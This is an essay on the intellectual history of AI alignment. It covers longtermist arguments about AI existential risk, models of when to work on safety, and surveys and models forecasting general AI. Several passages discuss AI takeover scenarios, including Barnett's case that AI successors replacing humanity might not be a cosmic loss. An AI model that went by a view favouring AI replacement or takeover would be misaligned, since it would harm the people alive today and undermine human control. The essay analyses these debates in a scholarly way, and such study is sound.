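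When MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, he was naming a view that Bostrom had been defending for fourteen years. Toby Ord gave it its best-known popular statement in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. AI whose goals conflict with ours accounted for more than half of that risk, at one in ten. If the risk is that high, the case for acting doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number. Häggström's worry therefore applies much less to Ord's argument than to Bostrom's 2013 argument, but Ord's depends on the quality of his estimates, which are one philosopher's judgement.

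In 2021 the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended the stronger thesis, strong longtermism. Roughly, they argued that in the most important decisions people face today, an option is close to the best overall only if it is close to the best for the far future. In one example unrelated to AI, they estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost about fourteen cents per expected life saved, counting future lives.

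Strong longtermism also doesn't commit anyone to Bostrom's list of priorities. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, rejects the rule on longtermist grounds, because many other projects may do as much good in expectation. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and, if it survives, will achieve half of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005 of the value of the best possible future. Raising the share of potential achieved by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. If the two gains are equally hard to achieve, a longtermist who accepts these numbers has more reason to improve institutions or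 moral attitudes than to prevent extinction.

### Whether later dangers cancel the gain

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the moral premises for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. When Bostrom compares a percentage point of risk with 10 million years of delay, the point refers to the chance that humanity ever colonises the supercluster. Reducing this century's risk by one point raises that chance by a full point only if later centuries are safe. If each later century is also highly risky, humanity will probably still die out, just somewhat later.

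Thorstad starts with a model taken from Ord. Each century of human life has the value *v*, and in each century there is the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

The whole future is worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the century itself plus everything one can expect afterwards. The gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only the value of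 one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

Many people who urge work on existential risk cite alarming probabilities, such as Ord's one in six, to show how much the work matters. In Thorstad's models, such high probabilities don't strengthen the case for the work and often weaken it. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed amount, rather than by a fraction, is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow with the square of its distance from now, to allow for larger and happier populations. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 495 times the value of the present century if the risk is 2 per cent, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 per cent.

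The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Ord's precipice is the same idea. Thorstad models it as a limited period with a risk of 20 per cent per century, followed by a much lower risk. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life as valuable as the present one.

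| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. A civilisation with a 0.01 per cent risk per century lasts a million years on average. For it to last the billion years that Bostrom's figure assumes, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there.

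Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why existential risk should fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But India and China each already hold more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so a single world government would have less than seven times as many people to care about as either country's government does now. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to twenty, the increase for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, but thinks the pessimists need an effect orders of magnitude stronger. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better argument, that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a system for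 deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth.

In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. This possibility is the most important one for alignment, because an aligned superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described might keep the risk low for as long as it existed, while one that went wrong would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the astronomical case for arms control or disease prevention more than the case for alignment. But defenders of alignment must still argue that a superintelligence would make the world safe almost for ever, which is a much bolder claim than that AI is dangerous.

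### Whether AI successors would be a loss

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that since experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over twenty years, it is not credible that anyone can know the effects of an AI policy over a billion. He makes an exception for deflecting a large asteroid. If the asteroid killed everyone and left a barren planet, the loss would plainly be permanent, and deflecting it would help life from Earth spread through the cosmos.

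Barnett denies that AI is like the asteroid, because machines able to wipe out humanity would presumably still exist afterwards. They might build a civilisation and colonise the galaxies that people would have colonised. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the galaxies could still be settled. He therefore thinks that the deaths should be weighed against the lives that faster medical progress could save, and that Bostrom's enormous estimates of future lives should be left out of the comparison.

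Barnett is partly right about what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as a disaster for "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include AI, so the death of every human being doesn't automatically qualify. But Barnett also describes the original argument as being about the elimination of all intelligent life, which leaves out half of the definition. A future that permanently and drastically falls short of what was possible also counts, and Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator would create such a future. The dispute therefore depends on whether the AI successors' lives would have value.

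One reason to think they wouldn't is that the machines might not be conscious. Bostrom has described such a world, full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them, as a Disneyland without children. Barnett replies that nobody has justified the belief that only biological brains can produce what matters morally. Some of his opponents use Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ lives, which consists entirely of minds running on computers, so they have already accepted that a digital mind can have a life worth living. They can still argue that these particular machines would lack consciousness, or use the figure for biological people instead.

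A conscious machine could also live badly, or spend a galaxy's resources on something pointless. Barnett's answer about consciousness doesn't address that possibility, which alignment researchers have mostly had in mind since Yudkowsky and Bostrom began writing about machines with the wrong goals.

David Denkenberger replied to Barnett's post that, with so many lives at stake, a difference in value of one part in a billion between a human-controlled universe and an AI-controlled one would still outweigh everybody alive today. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, so the gain would be some extra time in charge of the Earth rather than the whole cosmic future. Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control in the end, but said that the stakes stay astronomical unless the loss is certain. He is right arithmetically, since a billionth of 10²³ lives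 is 10¹⁴. But an argument that rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting control is the kind of reasoning that made Häggström uneasy. It is much more persuasive from someone who puts the chance at one in ten, and the two estimates differ because of beliefs about AI, not moral philosophy.

### If only existing people count

The argument changes most for someone who holds a person-affecting view. *Astronomical Waste* already considered a utilitarian who cares only about existing people and those who will exist anyway, and concluded that in practice this means people now alive. Almost anything that changes the course of the world also changes which couples have children and when, so different choices lead to different future people. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born.

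What a person-affecting utilitarian should do depends on when advanced technology arrives. If nobody alive in 2003 will see it, extinction would take an average of about forty years of life from each of the six billion people living then. Bostrom placed that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the overriding priority. If some of those people might live to see the technology, they could gain enormously longer and better lives. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance that some would live that long below about 1 per cent. In that case, the person-affecting utilitarian should want the technology to be safe and to arrive before she and her contemporaries die. Bostrom concluded that she should put more emphasis on speed than other utilitarians do.

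For someone who leaves future generations out, the stakes of general AI depend greatly on when it arrives. This matters for the common account of the field's history. A researcher who worked on alignment while sure that general AI was 150 years away was almost certainly thinking of future generations, but one who expected it in twenty years could have been motivated by concern for them or for people already alive.

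Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the person-affecting case in detail. He compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. His simplest model has two options, to launch a superintelligence now or never. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

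(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Waiting is the more realistic alternative to launching now. While people wait, safety research lowers the risk *P*, but some of them die. Expected years of life, for a launch after *t* years, are

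40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*(*t*))

The first part is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well. In one example, the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Wait before launch | People now alive who reach it | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
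|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 |

With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years. After thirty years a launch would be nearly safe, but more than half of the people alive today would have died by then, so their average life expectancy would be slightly lower than with an immediate launch. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is only about eight months.

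Bostrom left the impersonal case for later work, but the same assumptions give a rough estimate for it. If the goal is a billion-year future and nothing else threatens humanity during the wait, the best time to launch is about 170 years away, when everyone now alive would be dead. The choice of moral view affects the answer far more than most of the technical assumptions do.

In his more elaborate models, which have several stages, he expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore favours what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building such a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

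Bostrom lists many limits to his analysis. The models leave out future generations, digital minds with moral status and anything else that an educated reader might find outlandish. Nobody can simply choose the date when superintelligence arrives. A badly run pause could push research into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

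The results are also less stable than the surgery comparison suggests. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching immediately. But if people also value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years. Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that we can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the more accurate "plausible" in the same sentence.

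The paper shocked Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He finds its exclusive attention to people now alive very unlike Bostrom, but it is less of a departure than he suggests. Besides the section in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom remarked in his 2002 paper that even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years later would be an existential disaster if we want people now alive to take part in it. He declined at the time to say whether we should want this.

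But Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom was irresponsible to publish this half of the analysis first, when AI companies were already racing. Bostrom can say that he was only following one moral view to its conclusion, but Häggström fears that people such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, will take it as encouragement. The other half may never appear, since Bostrom says it "might never get done".

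Häggström also objects that the model counts years and quality of life instead of what people want. He thinks most people would consider it mad to accept even a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom partly allows for this. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and in one version he makes each extra year worth less than the last, which lengthens the waits somewhat. But his model leaves out a living person's wish that humanity should continue after her death. Häggström has that wish, and it gives even someone who counts only the interests of living people a reason to care about the far future.

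His last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. The surgery comparison supports his objection, because a surgeon would be wrong to operate without consent even if the operation was likely to succeed.

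## Why work on a distant risk now: models of timing

On Bostrom's argument, the stakes of general AI are equally high whenever it arrives, but someone who accepts the argument could still leave the problem to a later generation. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that was sensible. In a 2015 interview published by Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars in a few hundred years and find it crowded, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison in Fortune (2016), which reported that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

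Ng thought the danger was hundreds or even thousands of years away. He also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015, so he didn't know how anyone could do useful work on the danger yet.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long a solution will take to prepare, as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long it would take. Russell also thought Mars was a bad comparison, because nobody is about to move billions of people there, whereas researchers already devote huge resources to making AI more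 capable. He thought this work was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Under Russell's rule, some distant problems can wait. If a solution takes 30 years and general AI is 50 years away, the work can wait for 20 years, or much longer if Ng was right about the date. The rule mainly supports an early start for people who are unsure of both numbers, since they can't make up for a late start. It is a weaker answer to Ng's point about algorithms, because engineers know what an asteroid is, but in 2015 nobody knew how general AI would work.

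### Ord on what to do early

Ord had accepted much of Ng's second point before Ng made it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated July 2014, he wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to prevent it. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. Other things being equal, an hour of work on a risk is therefore worth more the later it is done.

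Some kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord called one of them course setting, which means checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. The longer people follow a wrong course, the more effort they waste. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse, also brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner.

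The last kind is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Ord was least certain about what he called serial depth. Some research may have to go through a long series of steps however many people work on it, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. This is a reason to start early, and Russell's reply to Ng depends heavily on it. But the examples Ord knew from business involved a couple of years at most, so they hardly justified starting decades ahead.

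Ord inferred from a survey of experts that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He therefore found it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures were guesses, and he suggested that somebody build quantitative models. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building and course setting to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to technical work. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing, because of its effect on direction and growth.

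By this reasoning, someone who expected general AI in thirty years had plenty to do, but little of it was alignment research. Ord therefore disagreed with Ng less about technical work than about whether anything else was worth doing first.

An invented example shows how much the value of recruiting depends on when general AI arrives. Suppose a year of recruiting produces one new researcher, who then needs two years of training. The recruit starts work after three years, and so contributes 27 person-years if general AI is 30 years away and none if it is three years away. A year of direct work yields one person-year in either case.

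| General AI arrives in | Direct work | Recruiting, if the recruit stays | Recruiting, if the recruit leaves after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 30 years | 1 | 27 | 5 |

The last column changes only the assumption that the recruit stays in the field. Recruiting is still better than direct work if general AI is more than four years away, but its advantage at 30 years falls from 27:1 to 5:1. The advantage also stops growing once general AI is more than eight years away.

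### Cotton-Barratt on uncertain dates

In the example, the recruiter knows when general AI will arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, considered what to do if nobody knows. He compared safety work aimed at general AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at it arriving "later", in 20 to 70 years. He wrote that almost everyone thought the later period much more likely, but he concluded that the field might still be doing too little to prepare for the earlier one.

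His main reason is that only people already working can help if AI comes soon, while many others will have time to help if it comes later. This matters because extra work has diminishing returns. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 10, 100 or 1,000 person-years. Increasing the total work from 10 to 100 person-years then raises the chance of success by as much as increasing it from 100 to 1,000. One extra person-year is therefore worth about ten times as much when the total is ten times smaller.

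Cotton-Barratt wrote S for the problem of AI arriving soon and L for the problem of AI arriving later. The value *v* of a little extra work on each compares as follows:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant work done now will be, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. The factor *n* accounts for Ord's nearsightedness, since people can better judge what will be useful if AI comes soon. In the last fraction, L is in the numerator because additional work helps less on a problem that receives more work in total. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues at FHI.

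| Factor | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work received, later relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work for the early period was worth about three times as much as for the later one, even though the early period was less than a quarter as likely.

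That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work on both problems grows exponentially, so that anyone who raises the total done so far by 1 per cent keeps it 1 per cent higher for good. The amount of work still to come then drops out, and the comparison depends on *h*, the work already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

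With a median of 3 for the second fraction, the answer is 0.66, so work for the later period is worth about 1.5 times as much as work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He only weakly favoured more work on early arrival, but concluded more firmly that neither problem was hundreds of times more important than the other.

The estimates can't support much more than that. In the first model, the lowest figures for all three factors multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using another person's estimates could reverse the recommendation.

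His reasoning also changes the recruiting example. Suppose general AI will arrive in either 3 or 30 years, and the recruit stays. If every person-year counts equally, recruiting is better unless the chance of the early date is above 96 per cent. But if the later problem will receive ten times as much work, each person-year spent on it is worth a tenth as much, and direct work is better if the chance of the early date is above 72 per cent.

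Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid working on early arrival for fear of embarrassment. Even if someone is right that AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, preparing for it will look foolish afterwards 99 times out of 100. He also worried that if the field seemed confident that AI was coming soon and nothing happened, it would find it harder to get attention later.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

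Ord and Cotton-Barratt both assumed that people should be doing something about AI risk. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, questioned whether longtermists should spend so much of their effort on the risks of their own time. He observed that longtermists often also believed they were living at the most influential time ever, and he had the impression that many of those he knew put the chance above 30 per cent. But someone can think the far future matters most and still expect a later century to have far more effect on it.

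He defined how influential a time is as the amount of expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. A time can be dangerous without being influential if the people alive then can't do anything about the danger or don't understand it.

A later version of the argument, in MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), started from the number of people still to come. If there will be a hundred trillion, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that chance to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more probable if that person were in the group than if they were not. MacAskill put the same ratio at about three for a typical positive result in a well-run medical trial. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's case for a decisive moment in AI consisted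 of informal arguments, and MacAskill thought it more likely that the reasoning had gone wrong somewhere than that its conclusion was true.

He also argued from history that an educated European in 1600 would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by trying to improve the far future directly. Such a person believed in witches who summoned storms, had no modern science and accepted slavery. If knowledge and morals keep improving, people in 2026 may be in a similar position relative to their descendants.

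MacAskill took some of the evidence on the other side seriously. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a small group can affect everybody, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2 per cent a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's economic output for every atom in the galaxy. If new technologies decide the future, the decisive ones will probably come during a period of fast growth like this one. He accepted that history's most influential people could plausibly live within the next few millennia, but saw no strong reason to think they were already alive.

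Ord objected to MacAskill's starting probability and proposed one that gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill replied that being early should count as evidence, not be part of the starting probability. The dispute matters less for alignment than one might expect from such small probabilities, because in 2019 MacAskill himself found it plausible that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the decisive time would justify spending significant resources on what would then be the best work. His argument was mainly about how much to spend now and how much to save.

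### Investing and giving later

The economist Philip Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, worked out the case for investing money now to give later. MacAskill took his idea of influence partly from Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). In Trammell's basic model, the good a donor does depends on how much she spends, how fast returns diminish and how good the opportunities are at the time. A "patient philanthropist" invests until the opportunities are unusually good, even if that takes centuries. At 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

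A fund that old might lose its money to a government or drift from its purpose. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell very tentatively estimated, from a quick look at old foundations and religious orders, that this happens to about half a per cent of them a year. At that rate a fund has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, and its expected growth, after allowing for that risk, is still more than 6,000-fold.

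AI is the main exception. Trammell agreed with his interviewers that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors have only a brief opportunity to spend and shouldn't miss it, because AI might destroy humanity or make everyone so rich that nobody needs philanthropy. But he thought AI could also make saved money more useful, and he called the choice between spending and saving ambiguous if AI is more than about a decade away.

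This fits poorly with the common account of the field's history. If longtermists thought general AI was remote, their concern for the far future gave them a reason to work on it, but also a serious reason to save their money and let better-informed people deal with it later. The argument for spending on alignment research now is strongest for those who expect general AI soon. But MacAskill counts recruiting as investment, so a patient longtermist could consistently build up the field while putting off most of its research.

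The advice changed as the expected dates came closer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which treated timelines of under ten years as a real possibility, concluded that funders should probably increase spending immediately. In January 2026, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compared scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The earliest of these dates was about two years away, whereas Cotton-Barratt had used "soon" to mean twenty years.

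A note from Forethought added a factor that Cotton-Barratt had left out, how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated that this future would be worth 29 and 54 per cent more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Work by an experienced researcher who can start at once may reduce the risk of takeover more if automation comes in 2027, by enough to outweigh that difference. A funder's money probably won't, because new projects take time to absorb it, so a funder should plan for something closer to 2035. Forethought described the note as rough and admitted that the dates might have been ranked differently on another day.

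Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. His median date for transformative AI was by then 2038, twelve years away, but his 80 per cent range was 3 to 100 years. He wanted governments to prepare for early arrival, but he thought that people already working on AI risk probably undervalued projects needing five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

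### Advice and practice

These models describe what a person should do, given their belief about when general AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt hoped to guide researchers towards more effective projects, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The models aren't evidence that anyone took the advice, and the founders can't have, because Ord's essay appeared about eleven years after MIRI turned to alignment. MIRI did put recruiting first between 2006 and 2012, much as Ord later recommended, though not only for reasons of timing.

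The estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected are better evidence of what people believed. The median response at FHI made general AI between four and five times as likely to arrive in the later period as within twenty years. FHI was already employing technical safety researchers, so it was paying for work on a problem that most respondents probably thought was more than twenty years away. But the estimates don't show whether that belief affected what anyone chose to study.

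In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that he hesitated to start writing *The Precipice* because he thought general AI might be too close for a book to matter. He wrote it anyway, and many people working on the largest risks have since told him that it inspired them to do so. After it came out, he thought there wasn't enough time for another book, but he now considers that argument weaker than he had believed.

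## How far away general AI seemed: forecasts and surveys

Few AI researchers shared Ng's view that the danger was hundreds of years away, but many in the 2000s expected general AI to take a very long time. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the summer project that launched the field, audience members voted on the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published the count, which came from the organisers. Of 123 voters, nine expected it within 25 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

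Press coverage gave the same impression. Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, reported from the conference that developers clearly "still have far to go".

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, later MIRI's director, for two weaknesses in the vote. Many of the voters were probably students, and some may have thought the question covered consciousness. Someone who doubts that a machine can ever be conscious could vote "never" and still expect machines to do all human work within decades. But even without the "never" votes, 50 of the remaining 73 voters chose more than 50 years.

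### Specialist meetings and the poll of 2012 and 2013

People who attended meetings about general AI gave earlier dates in two polls whose results Müller and Bostrom collected. At a 2009 conference on general AI, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people, who gave even odds of a machine passing for a person in conversation by 2040 and of one doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom got 35 anonymous replies at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. The median date for even odds of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

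Müller and Bostrom then ran their own, larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. The median dates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

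The 2040 figure mostly reflects one of the four groups surveyed. People from two conferences on general AI in Oxford gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 for people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The most cited authors are the best guide to what established researchers thought, but only 29 of them answered. The response rate was 65 per cent for the Oxford conferences and about 10 per cent for the Greek association.

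People who think the subject is silly are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email, but only three then took part. Those three didn't expect general AI especially late, but they were too few to show what the other non-respondents thought.

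The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, later than the median, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few gave very late dates. Both averages leave out the seven people who answered "never".

Respondents who expected to wait decades for general AI could still be worried about it. On average, they gave a 31 per cent chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. The most cited authors put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent, and people from the Oxford conferences put it at 24 per cent. These groups differed much less on when general AI would arrive than on how dangerous it would be. The question predates the alignment field. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual machine takeover. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible,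 and most of the rest called it substantial.

### Machine-learning authors, 2016 to 2023

Later surveys are much larger. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because it requires that unaided machines be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. The date for even odds was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the third.

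The expected date therefore moved by thirteen years in about one year, after moving by one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many participants, but the researchers found that the wider sample made no notable difference to opinion.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance in 5 years, 50 per cent in 20 and 90 per cent in 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The dates above are the years in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, not medians of individual answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

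The wording of the question has a far larger effect. Some respondents had to say when machines could do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Doing every task would seem to include doing every job, but the date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. In 2022 it was 2164. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. People may think of jobs as involving more physical work. Respondents also had to consider particular occupations first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties.

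The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. The first group's answers put even odds 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. The published date gives both forms equal weight, though nobody knows which is more accurate.

A writer can therefore quote 2116 to show that AI researchers in 2023 thought general AI was remote, or 17 years to show the opposite. Comparisons between years are more reliable, because respondents answered the same questions each time. Both forms of the question about tasks gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

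### How biological anchors produces a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimates, without polling anyone, when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, called biological anchors, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ operations per second, with a wide range of uncertainty.
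2. Estimate how much computation it would take to *train* a machine of similar ability. A low estimate is what one brain does while growing up, which is 10¹⁵ operations for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), or 10²⁴ in total. A very high one is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which she based on how much training neural networks need as they grow.
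3. Project how fast computation will get cheaper, how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, and how much more money companies will spend.
4. For each year, find the probability that the amount needed is no more than the largest project can afford.

A simplified example with round numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose training needs 10³⁴ operations, a dollar buys 10¹⁷ and the largest project can spend a billion dollars. It can then afford 10²⁶ operations, which is too few by a factor of 10⁸, or about 27 doublings. If prices halve every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the need at the same rate, and spending doubles every two years, the project gains 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. The wait is

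log₂(10³⁴ / 10²⁶) / 1.3 ≈ 20 years

The result depends surprisingly little on the biology. If training needs a hundred times more computation, the wait grows by only about five years. The economics matter more. If spending stays at a billion dollars, the wait becomes 33 years. The model also assumes that enough computation, with steadily improving algorithms, is sufficient for general AI, so anyone who thinks it requires a new idea, as Ng did, has no reason to accept the model's date.

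In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, because she had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be transformative enough, and that training it might need less computation than she had assumed.

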